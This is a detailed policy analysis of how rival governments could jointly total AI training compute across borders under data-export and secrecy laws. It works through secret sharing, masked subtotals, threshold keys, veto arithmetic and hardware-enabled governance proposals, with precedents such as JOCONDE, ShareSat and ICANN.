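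A Chinese operator that joined a reporting scheme by choice would still need approval to share its data. Earlier drafts of the law covered only data that a foreign authority had requested, but the final text dropped that condition, as the Chinese law firm Global Law Office (2021) points out. Gibson Dunn (2021) noted soon after the law's adoption that it doesn't identify the competent authority, so the operator might not know whom to ask.

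It is unclear whether a computing party counts as a foreign law enforcement body. A foreign regulator that can fine companies probably does, while a university that adds up random numbers probably doesn't. The answer is less clear when a private institution receives the shares but a foreign authority will use the result. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) found it similarly unclear whether a company in a lawsuit needed approval to give data directly to a private opponent when a foreign court's rules required it.

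Whether Article 36 applies depends on where the data is stored, which matters for Chinese companies that train models in Southeast Asia. If a Chinese company runs a data center in Malaysia and keeps the logs there, the article doesn't cover them. If it copies the logs to its headquarters in China and deletes the originals, it needs approval to give them to Malaysia's government. A reporting agreement could avoid this problem by requiring operators to keep a full set of records in the host country.

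China has separate rules for "important data", defined roughly as data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China before sending important data abroad, whoever receives it. Under rules from March 2024, a company doesn't have to treat data as important for this purpose unless the authorities have told it to or have published a notice covering that kind of data.

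This definition is unusually favorable to exporting shares because it depends on the harm that a leak could cause. Leaking 712 alone couldn't harm anyone, so a company could argue that a single share is never important data, even if the 40 behind it is. The administration might answer that it has to assess the whole export, including where 250 and 78 are going. It has published no decision on this question.

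State secrets are the hardest case. China's revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, requires agencies to protect data that becomes a state secret when combined, even if the separate pieces were not secret. A site report might therefore be ordinary business data while the national subtotal is a state secret. The Cryptography Law also requires state-approved ciphers for sending secrets, and an international computing party couldn't use those ciphers because they are secret themselves. If China classified its compute subtotal, splitting it into shares by a public method would probably not be a lawful way to send it, even if the method were mathematically secure. Officials would have to declassify the figure or approve an exception.

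China's Commerce Ministry can also forbid companies to comply with foreign laws it considers unjustified, under blocking rules that Chen (2025) discusses together with Article 36 in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. A reporting requirement that A imposed on its own could easily provoke such an order, but one that China had negotiated would not.

### The United States

The Justice Department's bulk data rule is the US law that deals most directly with disguised data, but its subject is sensitive data about Americans, not AI compute. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), limits transactions that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela or Cuba access to large amounts of such data. It took effect in April 2025 and was still in the federal code in July 2026.

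The rule covers data such as health and financial records, genetic data and precise locations. It generally applies to health or financial data on 10,000 or more people. It doesn't cover a company's FLOP count, so it wouldn't stop an American operator from sending a compute report to China.

The rule's definition of bulk data in Section 202.206, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Bulk U.S. sensitive personal data* (2025), includes sensitive data "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted". Congress or an agency could use the same wording for compute reports, which would then clearly cover encrypted reports. The wording doesn't mention shares, but an official would have a good argument for including them.

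Covered data can still leave the country in some transactions, such as vendor contracts, if the company follows security requirements from the government's cybersecurity agency. Perkins Coie's *CISA Security Requirements Restricted Data Transactions Under New DOJ Rule* lists homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, among the accepted techniques, but companies may not store the keys in any of the six countries. If a future law applied this condition to compute reports, China couldn't hold part of a shared decryption key, and a joint US-China system would be illegal under US law.

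American export controls take nearly the opposite approach to encryption. Under *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sending unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if the material is end-to-end encrypted to certain standards and the sender does not intentionally store it in an arms-embargoed country such as China. A compute total probably isn't "technology" in this sense, because it doesn't tell anyone how to make or use anything. But the rule shows that a government can treat encrypted data as legally different from readable data.

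Shares may not qualify for this exception. The data must stay encrypted until it reaches the intended recipient, and shares meet that condition because the computing parties add them without rebuilding the figure. But nobody else may get the means of decryption. A gives the other two shares to other computing parties, and those shares are arguably the means of decrypting the first. The law-firm note *US State Department Opens the Door to Use Encryption Carve Out* reports that tokenization, which replaces a figure with a stand-in, doesn't qualify under the similar rule for military data. Neither department has said whether a share counts as a token, and an official could easily decide that it does.

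No general US law keeps an American company from sending its own compute figures abroad, though its contracts may. Once the government has the figures, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose confidential business information unless the law authorizes it. The 2009 executive order on classification also lets agencies classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that needs protection. As in China, the national subtotal could therefore be secret even though the reports behind it are not.

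### India and the United Arab Emirates

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the government restrict transfers of personal data to countries it names, and most of the act's duties take effect in May 2027. The act doesn't cover a company's compute figures. A more relevant rule, from India's computer emergency agency, has required data centers since 2022 to keep their system logs for 180 days within Indian jurisdiction. The agency later explained that companies may also store logs abroad if they can produce them on request. An operator could therefore send a share, or even a copy of the underlying records, abroad without breaking this rule.

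The United Arab Emirates' 2021 personal data law also doesn't cover company figures. It excludes government data and companies in free zones with their own data laws, so the rules can depend on where a data center is. A report on a state-backed AI campus would more likely fall under secrecy laws that protect government and defense information. Neither country has a published ruling on shares.

### From one share to the total

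The table shows how these laws would apply to three numbers from the example if A were each country in turn. A has only one site, so its report and its national subtotal are both 40. The answers are interpretations of the laws, not decisions by any authority.

| If A is | Sending the share 712 abroad | Sending the subtotal of 40 abroad | Passing the total of 105 to another state |
|---|---|---|---|
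| An EU member | Probably allowed, unless a foreign government orders a cloud company to do it | Restricted if a foreign government orders it; national secrecy law may also apply | Probably outside Article 32 if an official body holds it |
| China | Needs approval if a foreign authority receives it and a share counts as data; unclear for a private computing party | Needs approval, possibly a security assessment, and may be a state secret | Needs approval if it is stored in China and goes to a foreign authority |
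| The United States | Probably allowed | Allowed for a company; officials need legal authority, and the figure may be classified | Same as for the subtotal |

The subtotal is the most sensitive of the three because it can be read immediately. A national authority would normally split it into shares, so the person who creates them may need clearance to see the subtotal. A's law can require this clearance even if the shares are never sent anywhere.

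Party 1 adds the 712 to its shares from B and C and sends the receiver only the sum, 377. If each government had a legal claim over anything calculated from its data, A, B and C would all have to approve the export of 377. The receiver would then need three more approvals to share the 105. These approvals could easily cause long delays, so a workable agreement has to treat approval of the first transfer as covering the sums calculated from it.

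But C can't ignore the final total, because A may be able to work out C's 30 from it. Whether C's law allows the total to be shared should therefore depend on what each receiver already knows, much as the EU court considered what Deloitte could find out. D doesn't know the figures for A and B, so C could reasonably share the total with D but not with A.

Technical choices can make these questions easier by keeping more of the data in its home country, but at least one number will always have to be exported. There are three main ways to get permission to export it.

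### Three legal routes

A treaty gives the strongest protection. Article 32 of the Data Act recognizes foreign orders based on an international agreement, and under China's Article 36, the authorities handle foreign requests according to treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. The US bulk data rule also exempts transactions that an international agreement requires or authorizes. The members could settle the status of shares by agreeing that sending a share under the treaty does not count as disclosing the figure behind it, as long as no institution outside the sender's country holds enough shares to rebuild that figure.

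The treaty would have to cover routine reporting explicitly. Several EU governments recently asked the Council to make clear that the GDPR allows periodic and automatic exchanges of tax data with countries outside the EU. In response, the June draft adds an explanatory recital and a small amendment to Article 49, which covers exceptions to the transfer rules. These governments have exchanged tax data for years and still wanted confirmation, so a new compute agreement shouldn't leave the question to interpretation. However, a treaty can take years, and some members may have to change their own laws before they can follow it.

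Transfer between governments is quicker to set up. The operator reports to its host state under domestic law, and a national authority creates the shares and sends them. No company has to answer a foreign order, so Article 32 mostly does not apply. In China, this also fits official policy. Pekingnology's *On cross-border data access* explains that companies should direct foreign agencies to judicial assistance or diplomatic channels instead of answering them directly. But those channels were built for single requests and are poorly suited to delivering a number every two weeks. The host government would also see the figure before it is split into shares, and no export law would reveal whether the government had changed it.

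The governments could instead ask each regulator to approve a fixed report format in advance, containing a random-looking number, a run number, a reporting period and the name of the computing party. A's regulator would examine the format once, and any transfer that matched it would be legal without further review. China's export assessments could support this, because an approval lasts three years and can cover repeated transfers with the same purpose, type of data and recipient. A change in any of these would need a new assessment, so replacing a computing party could interrupt reporting. The American bulk data rule provides for general licenses, which allow a whole class of transactions, and a future compute rule could do the same.

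The regulator would have to look closely at the parts of the format that aren't disguised. A share reveals nothing about the 40, but an attached run number reveals that the developer trained in A during that period, which a rival might find more useful than the amount. Each member could hide this by sending shares for every registered run, including shares of zero for runs it doesn't host. Most of the exports the regulator approved would then be shares of zero, which ought to make approval easier.

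Advance approval is the weakest of the three protections, because a regulator can usually withdraw it. It could be enough for a trial among allies that uses invented figures. Rivals would probably do better with a treaty that puts the format in an annex and has national authorities send the reports. If relations got worse, a member could block the reports only by openly breaking the treaty. The annex would let a technical committee change the format without reopening the treaty.

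## Computing the total while reports stay in their own country

If the law lets each country send one number abroad, the governments still have to choose which number to send. The logs and site reports can stay in their own country if operators send only shares, or if each country either masks its national subtotal or encrypts it under a joint key. All three methods give a total of 105 in the example. They differ mainly in who sees the national subtotals and in what happens when a country pulls out.

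### Shares from the operators

If the operators split their figures into shares themselves, no government has to see its own national subtotal. Suppose country A's 40 units in the earlier example came from two operators that had done 25 and 15. Each operator would send one share to each computing party, which would add it to all the other shares it received, and nobody would calculate the subtotal of 40.

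This makes it harder for a host government to lower its subtotal before anyone else sees it, though the government could still pressure the operators. It also sends more numbers across borders, because each site has to send a share to every foreign computing party.

If the operator in C sends nothing, the computing parties can still add up the other figures and get 75, and the receiver might think the run was legal. The receiver therefore needs both the total and a list of the sites that reported. If C withdraws after its operator has sent the shares, the computing parties can still finish the sum unless C controls one of them and orders it to stop.

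A computing party can also change the answer. If party 3 sends 818 instead of 828, the total falls to 95 and nothing looks wrong. A common defense is to give every figure a second disguised copy, multiplied by a secret number. If the secret number is 7, the two totals should be 105 and 735. A party that takes 10 off the first total would have to take 70 off the second to go unnoticed, but it doesn't know the 7 because the computing parties hold that number only as shares. A working system would use a much larger secret number, which would be practically impossible to guess.

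### Masked national subtotals

Masking needs no computing parties. Each pair of countries agrees on a secret random number, which one country adds to its subtotal and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B agree on 300, A and C on 120, and B and C on 50. All sums are again modulo 1000.

| Country | Subtotal | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | + 300 + 120 | 460 |
| B | 35 | − 300 + 50 | 785 |
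| C | 30 | − 120 − 50 | 860 |
| **Sum modulo 1000** | **105** | **0** | **105** |

B's calculation gives −215, which becomes 785 after adding 1,000, and C's −140 becomes 860 in the same way. The three numbers add up to 2,105, so the receiver drops the thousands and keeps 105. The masks cancel because each one is added once and subtracted once.

Only one number per country crosses the border in each reporting period, apart from the messages that set up the masks. Only a country's own national authority sees its subtotal. A can't unmask C's 860, because it knows the 120 but not the 50. A and B could unmask it together, but they could also find C's figure by subtracting their own from the total, so the masked numbers reveal nothing beyond what the total does.

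If C withdraws before sending its number, the receiver has only 460 and 785, which add up to 245 modulo 1000. The true sum for A and B is 75. The other 170 comes from the masks they share with C, which no longer cancel. The receiver therefore gets no usable total, but nobody can mistake an incomplete sum for a legal run.

A and B could repair the sum by disclosing the 120 and the 50. But if C's 860 then arrived late, the receiver could add 170 to it and recover C's 30 from the result, 1,030. Starting again with new masks wouldn't solve this, because anyone who had both the total without C, 75, and the total with C, 105, could subtract to get C's 30. The agreement needs a firm deadline, after which C sends nothing for that period.

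The masks also have to be new each period. If A reused its masks and sent 470 in the next period, the receiver would know that A's subtotal had risen by 10. And if an official in B subtracted 310 instead of 300 by mistake, the total would be 95. It would be safer for each pair of governments to have their software generate the masks from a secret they had already exchanged. Each pair needs its own secret, so three countries need three and 20 would need 190.

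Masking also always gives the receiver the exact total, so it can't provide the yes-or-no answer that would suit rival governments better. Nor does it stop a national authority from entering a false subtotal, even a negative one. If B entered −35, the total would be only 35, and B would have hidden some of A's and C's work as well as its own.

### Encryption under a joint key

With a joint key, anyone can encrypt a figure, but several institutions have to cooperate to decrypt one. Some forms of encryption also let people add figures without decrypting them. In a very simplified version, A turns its 40 into 2^40, B turns its 35 into 2^35, and C turns its 30 into 2^30. Multiplying the three gives 2^105, whose exponent is the sum of the three figures. Real systems also mix in random numbers, because otherwise anyone could recognize 2^40.

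Each national authority sees its own subtotal and sends one encrypted number abroad. Anybody can add the encrypted numbers, and a quorum of key-share holders then decrypts the total. Fabianek and colleagues note that computing on encrypted data generally takes less communication than secure multiparty computation but more computation on a single server. The difference hardly matters when adding a few subtotals, though comparing the encrypted sum with a cap would take more work.

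If C sends nothing, the others get 75, as they do with shares. If C leaves after sending its number, they can still get 105 if the remaining key-share holders form a quorum. But that quorum could decrypt C's own number instead of the sum, so C's protection depends on who holds the key shares and what they agree to decrypt.

| | Operators' shares | Masked subtotals | Joint key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crosses the border | Shares for each site | One masked number per country | One encrypted number per country |
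| Who sees C's national subtotal | Nobody has to | C's authority | C's authority |
| Who could uncover C's figure | All the computing parties together | A and B together | A quorum of key-share holders |
| If C never sends its figure | The sum is 75 | No usable total | The sum is 75 |
| If C leaves after sending it | 105, if every computing party continues | 105 | 105, if a quorum remains |

Masking is probably the easiest method to start with for a small group of countries that report reliably and don't mind sharing the total. A joint key works better when countries join and leave. Rivals that want only a yes or no would do better with shares, but they would have to agree on which parties do the computing.

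### Where the computing parties should stand

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, worked on a similar problem in JOCONDE, a project on joint calculations with confidential data. *JOCONDE D1.1 Usage Scenarios and System Requirements* (Talviste, Tali and colleagues, 2025) calls for at least three computing parties for each calculation. These must be separate legal entities with no common authority and no shared interest that would tempt them to collude. More parties would make collusion harder, but each one adds cost and another way for the system to fail.

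Under these rules, A couldn't provide two computing parties by choosing a ministry and a state university. Putting the parties in different countries isn't enough either. Three institutions in Switzerland, Singapore and Brazil might all rent their servers from the same American cloud company, and the US government could then order that company to hand over data from all three.

JOCONDE also lets an organization that supplies data run one of the computing parties. If every share is needed to recover a figure, this is the strongest protection available to rivals, because C has to trust only itself. But any computing party can then block the total by refusing to take part, as Talviste and colleagues acknowledge.

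The last party to send its sum could also cheat. Suppose C waits until it has received 377 and 900, adds its own 828, and learns that the run has broken the cap. It could then claim a technical fault and withhold its sum, leaving the others without the total. Fabianek and colleagues list an optional guarantee called fairness, under which cheaters get the result only if the honest parties do. But in general, no method can provide it when most of the parties might cheat. The agreement could instead make a missing sum grounds for an inspection.

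A computing party in a neutral country would help members that don't run one themselves. If only A and C ran one each, B would have to trust them not to combine their shares. A third computing party in a neutral country would protect B as long as it stayed honest. The neutral government could still seize the server or give in to pressure from a larger ally, but the server would hold only one random-looking share of each figure.

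Estonia's "data embassy" in Luxembourg shows one way to limit the host country's power. Estonia keeps backup copies of important state databases in a Luxembourg government data center so that its government could keep working if an attack disabled its servers at home. Under an agreement the two countries signed in 2017, Luxembourg's officials can't enter the Estonian premises without Estonia's permission, much as with an ordinary embassy.

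A and C could each put a computing party in a room like this, perhaps in the same building. The host's courts and police couldn't seize the machines, and C could argue that a share sent to its own room had never left its control. But C's computing party still wouldn't be neutral, because C would control it. The host would also control the building's power and network connections. China might not accept Luxembourg as the host, because it belongs to both the EU and NATO. Estonia and Luxembourg are allies and built their data embassy for backups, so their example isn't evidence that rivals would trust the same arrangement.

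### Eurostat's JOCONDE project

Eurostat ran JOCONDE with Cybernetica, an Estonian security company, from April 2024 to March 2026. Under its design, each task starts with a document that specifies the calculation, who may supply data, and who may receive the result. *JOCONDE D4.1 System Specification and Architecture* (Tali, Kisand and colleagues, 2025) requires every organization that supplies data or receives a result to sign this document. Each computing party then sets up a separate virtual machine for that task.

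The same procedure would work well for a compute total. A, B and C could sign an instruction to add three figures, compare the sum with 100, and send the answer to four named governments. If A later asked for C's figure alone, one honest computing party could block the request. An organization that supplied data could also end the calculation if it detected a violation of the agreement.

Organizations that supply data disguise it before sending it, usually by splitting it into shares. Three computing parties then process the disguised data inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. The data must stay secret even if intruders get into two of the three parties. If a party tampers with the calculation, the system must stop instead of giving a wrong answer, and should identify that party. These are requirements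 in the specification, so they don't show how well a finished system would resist a hostile government.

In one of the planned tests, two countries would find out how many people appeared in both of their population registers without learning who those people were. Each register would have 50 million rows. The specification set a target of processing 100 million records in less than 72 hours. Adding up a few hundred site reports would take far less work than the planned tests, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

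*MPC-as-a-service system for official statistics* (Talviste, 2025) describes a system in which the computing parties can check the quality of hidden data before they use it. In a compute agreement, they could check that B's figure was between zero and the most its sites could have done, without seeing the figure. B could still leave out its own 35 units, but it couldn't enter −35 to hide other countries' work.

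According to Cybernetica, the project's legal analysis found that the system supports compliance with EU data protection law. This is encouraging for statistics offices, but it doesn't settle whether the system would comply with the secrecy and export rules that matter for compute reports. The project ended with specifications and a small-scale prototype, and left the production system to future projects.

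JOCONDE is good evidence that computing parties can be organized across borders, at least on paper. But its members would all work with Eurostat, which would decide who could join, approve each calculation by default, and have the power to stop one. Eurostat would never see the confidential data, but rivals would still have to agree on who would fill that role. Neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other the power to stop a calculation whenever it suspected abuse.

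### The UN's trials and a cancer registry

The UN PET Lab brings national statistics offices together to test privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs). Its first trial used import and export data from the United States, Britain, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands, according to The Living Library. The researchers looked for anomalies that might point to fraud or bad record keeping, a task similar to comparing an operator's report with a developer's. They tested several methods, including secure multiparty computation. But the data, on goods such as wood pulp and clocks, was already public, so a failure would not have exposed any secrets.

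In a later trial, the US Census Bureau, Statistics Canada and Italy's statistics office each installed PySyft, software that runs an outside researcher's code where the data is held. The data's owner reviews the code before running it and the result before releasing it. *Bridging Borders, Protecting Privacy*, by OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes PySyft, says that Statistics Canada matched records with the Italian office in February 2024 and with the Census Bureau in May. The researcher in the second test received only the number of matches, 813.

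The UN PET Lab ran the network gateway that connected the three offices, which suggests that an international body could do the same for compute reports without holding them. But the Census Bureau planned another phase with synthetic data before the partners tried private data, so the 2024 tests don't show that the offices would trust the system with real secrets. Reviewing code also works best when both sides want the project to succeed, because a rival could reject every request or take months to answer.

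A pilot between Britain and the United States involved a calculation more like adding up compute. England's disease registry and the US National Cancer Institute wanted to study childhood cancers so rare that a single country has too few patients. Government Digital Service's *Using Privacy Enhancing Technologies to Enable International Data Sharing* (2025) describes how each side calculates totals behind its own firewall and sends them encrypted to a trusted execution environment, where software decrypts and adds them. Neither side sees the other's totals.

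An exact sum of two figures would still reveal each one to whoever supplied the other, so the system adds random noise and hides any result below five. For a count of patients, the noise is set to change the result by about one on average, which is enough to obscure whether any one person is in the data. Hiding A's whole contribution of 40 units equally well would take noise of about 40 units, too much to tell whether the run had exceeded the cap by 5.

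The legal result was more promising. The English registry took about two months to complete an approval process that usually takes more than a year for international projects, and its staff could test the system with dummy data while lawyers and security experts reviewed it. As of October 2025, the partners expected to produce their first real statistics later that year. They were close allies with a shared medical purpose, so a review between rivals would probably be slower. Rivals would also have to trust the company that made the processor, which could be a problem for China if the company were American.

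### Calculating satellite collision risk

In 2009, an American and a Russian satellite collided and left more than 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Rival satellite operators could predict such collisions better if they shared precise orbits, but those orbits can be commercial or military secrets. Secure multiparty computation would let the operators calculate the risk of a collision without showing each other the orbits.

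DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked teams of cryptographers to work on this in 2010, according to Scientific American. *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis* (Kamm and Willemson, 2013) showed that computing parties could feasibly use hidden data to calculate the probability that two satellites would collide. Hemenway, Lu and colleagues worked on a more precise calculation in *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (2016). Cybernetica is now developing a system called ShareSat with funding from the European Space Agency.

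ShareSat splits orbital data among three servers and reveals only which satellites are at risk, the probability of a collision, and the estimated time when they will be closest. *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (Varkel, 2026) tested one step of ShareSat's calculation on four real trajectories from the space agency. The test removed a known position and had the servers estimate it from the positions before and after. The average error was about 15 kilometers when they used two neighboring positions, but 3 centimeters when they used six, which is well within the one-meter target.

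The computation Varkel tested is much harder than adding three compute figures, so the mathematics shouldn't prevent a cross-border total. But the protocol Varkel used guarantees secrecy only if the computing parties follow it. Rivals would need the stronger protection that JOCONDE specifies, in case a computing party deliberately changes its numbers.

ShareSat hasn't reached routine use. Cybernetica (2025) said in October that it had validated the system in a laboratory and was looking for a collision-avoidance service to integrate it. Lage, Hörmann and colleagues (2025), from the German Aerospace Center, proposed a different method, which does the calculation on encrypted data.

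The satellite work is the best of these examples for rivals, but rivals would have different incentives when reporting compute. If two satellite operators enter false orbits and their satellites collide, both lose. With compute, C might gain by entering a figure low enough to hide a breach, so a compute agreement needs inspections that a collision warning service might not need.

The protocol in the DARPA approach is public, so each participant can write its own software and the programs will still work together. This would suit rivals particularly well, because A and C wouldn't have to install code from each other or from a shared supplier. Each could have its own engineers write and inspect the program that handled its secret figures.

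## Rival governments as holders of key shares

Rivals that write their own software still have to agree on who can decrypt the total. If n holders each have one key share and the quorum is k, any k of them can decrypt it. Any n − k + 1 can block decryption by refusing, because that leaves only k − 1 holders. With seven holders and a quorum of five, any three can block it.

This arithmetic rules out some of what rivals would want from a joint key.

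### How to split a key

A straight line shows how a quorum of 2 works. Suppose the secret key is 6, and a line starts at height 6 and rises by 4 with every step to the right. Its height is 10 after one step, 14 after two and 18 after three, and each of three holders gets one of these heights. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 6. One holder can't, because a line through a single point can start at any height. Real systems work with remainders, as in the earlier example of shares, so one point gives no hint about the key.

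A quorum of 3 needs a curve that takes three points to determine, such as a parabola, and larger quorums need more complicated curves. Cryptographers call this method Shamir secret sharing.

Each holder applies its own key share to the encrypted total and publishes a partial result. Any k partial results are enough to decrypt the total, so the holders never have to put the key together. They can also create the key without anyone seeing it. Each holder draws a random curve and gives every other holder one point on it. Each then adds up the points it has, and the sum is its key share. Rivals would need this step, because a government that created the key by itself could keep a copy.

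### Why protection from a rival comes with a veto

Suppose A and B belong to one bloc, C leads a rival bloc, and the two blocs hold all the key shares. To ensure that A's bloc can't decrypt anything alone, C needs the quorum to be larger than the number of key shares A's bloc holds. But then A's bloc needs at least one holder from C's bloc to decrypt, so C's bloc can block any result by refusing. The same is true in reverse, so if neither bloc can decrypt alone, each has a veto, however many key shares there are.

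One possible solution is to add a neutral holder. The table shows what happens if each bloc has three key shares and a neutral institution has the seventh.

| Quorum | Refusals needed to block | Can one bloc open results alone? | Can one bloc and the neutral holder open them? | Can one bloc block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | 4 | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | 3 | No | No | Yes |
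| 6 | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | No | No | Yes |

With a quorum of 4, the neutral holder has the deciding vote. It can help A's bloc open the total when C objects, which is useful if C is hiding a breach. But the same four holders could also open C's own report of 30 units. With a quorum of 5, they can't do either without help from C's bloc, and either bloc can block an opening. The neutral holder isn't essential, because three holders from one bloc and two from the other are enough.

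A quorum of 5 still protects C less than it seems to. A's bloc and the neutral holder have four key shares, so they need only one of C's three holders, and one official is easier to bribe than a government. A quorum of 6 would require two of C's holders, but then losing any two shares would lock everyone out.

The blocs could do better by splitting the key twice. They would generate two random numbers that add up to the key, one for each bloc, then split each bloc's number among its three holders with a quorum of 2. Opening a result would take two holders from each bloc, and each bloc could lose one key share without harm. Each bloc would still have a veto, and no neutral holder would be needed.

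Adding neutral holders divides the deciding vote among them. With three neutral institutions, nine holders in all and a quorum of 5, a bloc would need two of the three to open a result or to block one. C would still have to accept that two institutions outside its control could help A's bloc read its report. Governments as suspicious of each other as those of the United States and China would probably insist on a veto instead, so the agreement has to keep working when a government uses its veto.

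### Lost key shares

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses, has a root key that lets computers check that the records at the top of the naming system are genuine. In 2010, ICANN gave shares for recovering the key's backup to seven people from different countries, including the United States and China. If every working copy of the key were lost, any five of the seven could unlock the backup, even if the other two had lost their shares.

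Three of the seven holders could block a recovery, but they couldn't stop the root key's everyday use, because ICANN keeps the working copies in its own secure facilities in the United States. The holders were technical experts who all wanted the internet to work. ICANN's arrangement is therefore only weak evidence that rival governments could share a key they needed every two weeks.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not recover the result of its 2025 election because one of its three trustees lost their part of the decryption key. Each trustee held one part, and decryption required all three. In the announcement, which Gutmann (2025) reposted in *When your security is too secure*, the association explained that it had set this requirement so that no two trustees could secretly read the votes. According to heise online's *WTF*, these cryptography professionals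 had apparently seen collusion as a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

The IACR reran the election and decided to switch to a quorum of 2 out of 3 trustees, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). The votes can now be decrypted even if one trustee loses a key, but any two trustees can read them by working together.

Governments could recover from a lost key in much the same way, by making a new key and resubmitting their reports from the operators' records. C might use the opportunity to change its 30 to 20, so the agreement could require each authority to prove that its new encrypted figure matches the old one. An authority can prove this without revealing the figure if it has kept the random numbers it used in the first encryption. It must also keep those numbers secret.

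If a whole bloc wants to keep the result from coming out, it can falsely claim to have lost its key shares, and a spare share won't help. Outsiders can't tell this from a real accident.

### Secret decryption and coercion

A quorum of share holders could decrypt C's own report without telling anyone. They would work on copies of the encrypted figure, so C's copy would look the same afterward.

Raising the quorum from 4 to 5 is the simplest remedy, but it gives each bloc a veto. Another is to keep each key share in a sealed device that records every use and decrypts only sums of at least three countries' figures, though the rivals would then have to trust the devices.

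The members could also make a new key for each reporting period and delete the old key shares once they had the answer. With a quorum of 5, C wouldn't have to trust the other four holders to delete theirs, because they could never reach the quorum once C's bloc had deleted its own three. But investigators who later wanted to check C's figure would have to get it from the operator's records, which might have disappeared by then.

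Coercion can lead to the same result as a secret agreement. A government can order a holder on its territory to hand over a key share, so three holders under one government protect a report no better than one would. Under a quorum of 4, the neutral holder is the obvious target, since pressure on that one institution could be enough to open C's report. With three neutral holders in different legal systems and a quorum of 6 out of 9, A's bloc would need key shares from all three. However, C's bloc would need only one of them to block a result.

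Key shares can also leak gradually through theft or bribery. The holders can counter this by changing all the key shares without changing the key. In the example with the line, they could add a second line that starts at zero and rises by 3 with each step. The new heights are 13, 20 and 27, but the combined line still starts at 6. If a thief has the old 10 from the first holder and steals the new 20 from the second, the line through those two points starts at zero, so the thief gets the wrong key.

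Each holder would contribute its own random line, so nobody would know the whole change. But the holders would have to delete their old key shares, and nobody can prove that a copy is gone. A holder that was offline during the change would also need help from the others to get a new key share. If the members refreshed the key often, one unreliable office could cause frequent delays.

### What hardware researchers learned about vetoes

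The most detailed published analysis of vetoes in AI agreements comes from proposals for AI chips that enforce rules on their users. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposed giving each chip a secure processor that checks whether a computation follows rules that several governments have set together. Several of the governments would have to sign any update to the rules. In *Part II* of a three-part study of the idea, Petrie and Aarne (2025) specified that a chip should accept an update only if enough parties on a fixed list had authorized it.

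These signatures approve changes to the rules on a chip and don't decrypt anything. But the counting is the same, and governments could abuse it in some of the same ways.

In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) start with a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, who must all sign every update. Each approver can veto a rule that it thinks serves someone else's political interests. But the rules then can't be stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept, and adding approvers makes agreement slower. Smaller states could share one approver's position, which would give them a reason to join.

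The alternative is to approve an update when k of the n votes favor it. Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to demand enough votes to block an update alone, because the others could otherwise pass a rule against a type of chip used mainly by that state. They give the necessary number as n − k, but it is n − k + 1. With seven votes and a quorum of five, two refusals still leave five signatures, so blocking takes three votes. A state might accept less than a veto if it didn't know whether it would be on the losing or the winning side.

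Chips also need regular updates to fix bugs and keep everyone on the same rules. Each update would therefore expire after, say, three months, and a chip without a new one would lock itself. Any approver could then threaten to shut down the world's AI chips by refusing to sign the next update. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of the approvers extend the current rules while negotiations continue.

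If one signature were enough to extend a set of rules, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its data centers. If extensions needed a majority of three approvers, two could refuse together and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that the key can't be used to approve two conflicting sets of rules. They leave the details to further research.

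When an update expires, chips could also fall back on permanent basic rules that allow small computations regardless of any vote. A state that lost a vote could then keep using its chips for ordinary work, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept an indefinite ban on frontier research. They also consider accepting the veto, on the grounds that all the major powers should have to consent to something as consequential as advanced AI.

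### Refusal and withdrawal

A joint decryption key is harder to protect with a fallback than chip rules are. If governments can't agree on new chip rules, the old ones can stay in force, and they can later replace a rule that turns out badly. But if a government refuses to decrypt a new total, an old total can't replace it, and nobody can make a report secret again once A has read it. Letting a majority decrypt during a dispute would remove the protection C joined for.

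The fallback should therefore apply to the training run instead of the key. Suppose the developer from A has reached 95 units and the members have confirmed that this is under the cap. The next answer would show that the cap has been passed, so A's bloc refuses to help decrypt it. The agreement could require the developer to pause after 14 days without an answer, so that refusing would set A back about as much as the answer itself.

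C could abuse this rule by refusing to decrypt a legal total just to stop A's developer, so the pause should apply only to developers from the bloc that refused. The members can tell which bloc refused because each partial result comes from a particular holder, but they would find it harder to tell a refusal from a power cut. A short grace period would help with real accidents, but it would also give a dishonest developer a few more days of training.

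If C's bloc leaves the agreement under a quorum of 5, it takes three key shares with it, and the remaining four can't open anything encrypted under that key. The others can make a new key for future reports, but the old ones stay closed. Members should therefore open each answer as soon as it is due. With a quorum of 4, A's bloc and the neutral holder could still open C's old reports after C had left. C would want all the key shares deleted before it left, but could confirm the deletion only of its own.

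Neither remedy matters much if leaving is worth more to a government than staying. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival blocs to compare the two. They set the value of cooperation at 1 and treat losing an AI race as being as bad as a catastrophe, with a value of zero. The first bloc to defect gains on average

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D)

where U(W) is the value of winning the race, P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Defection doesn't pay if the result is below 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a bloc needs a chance of more than 74% to make defection worthwhile.

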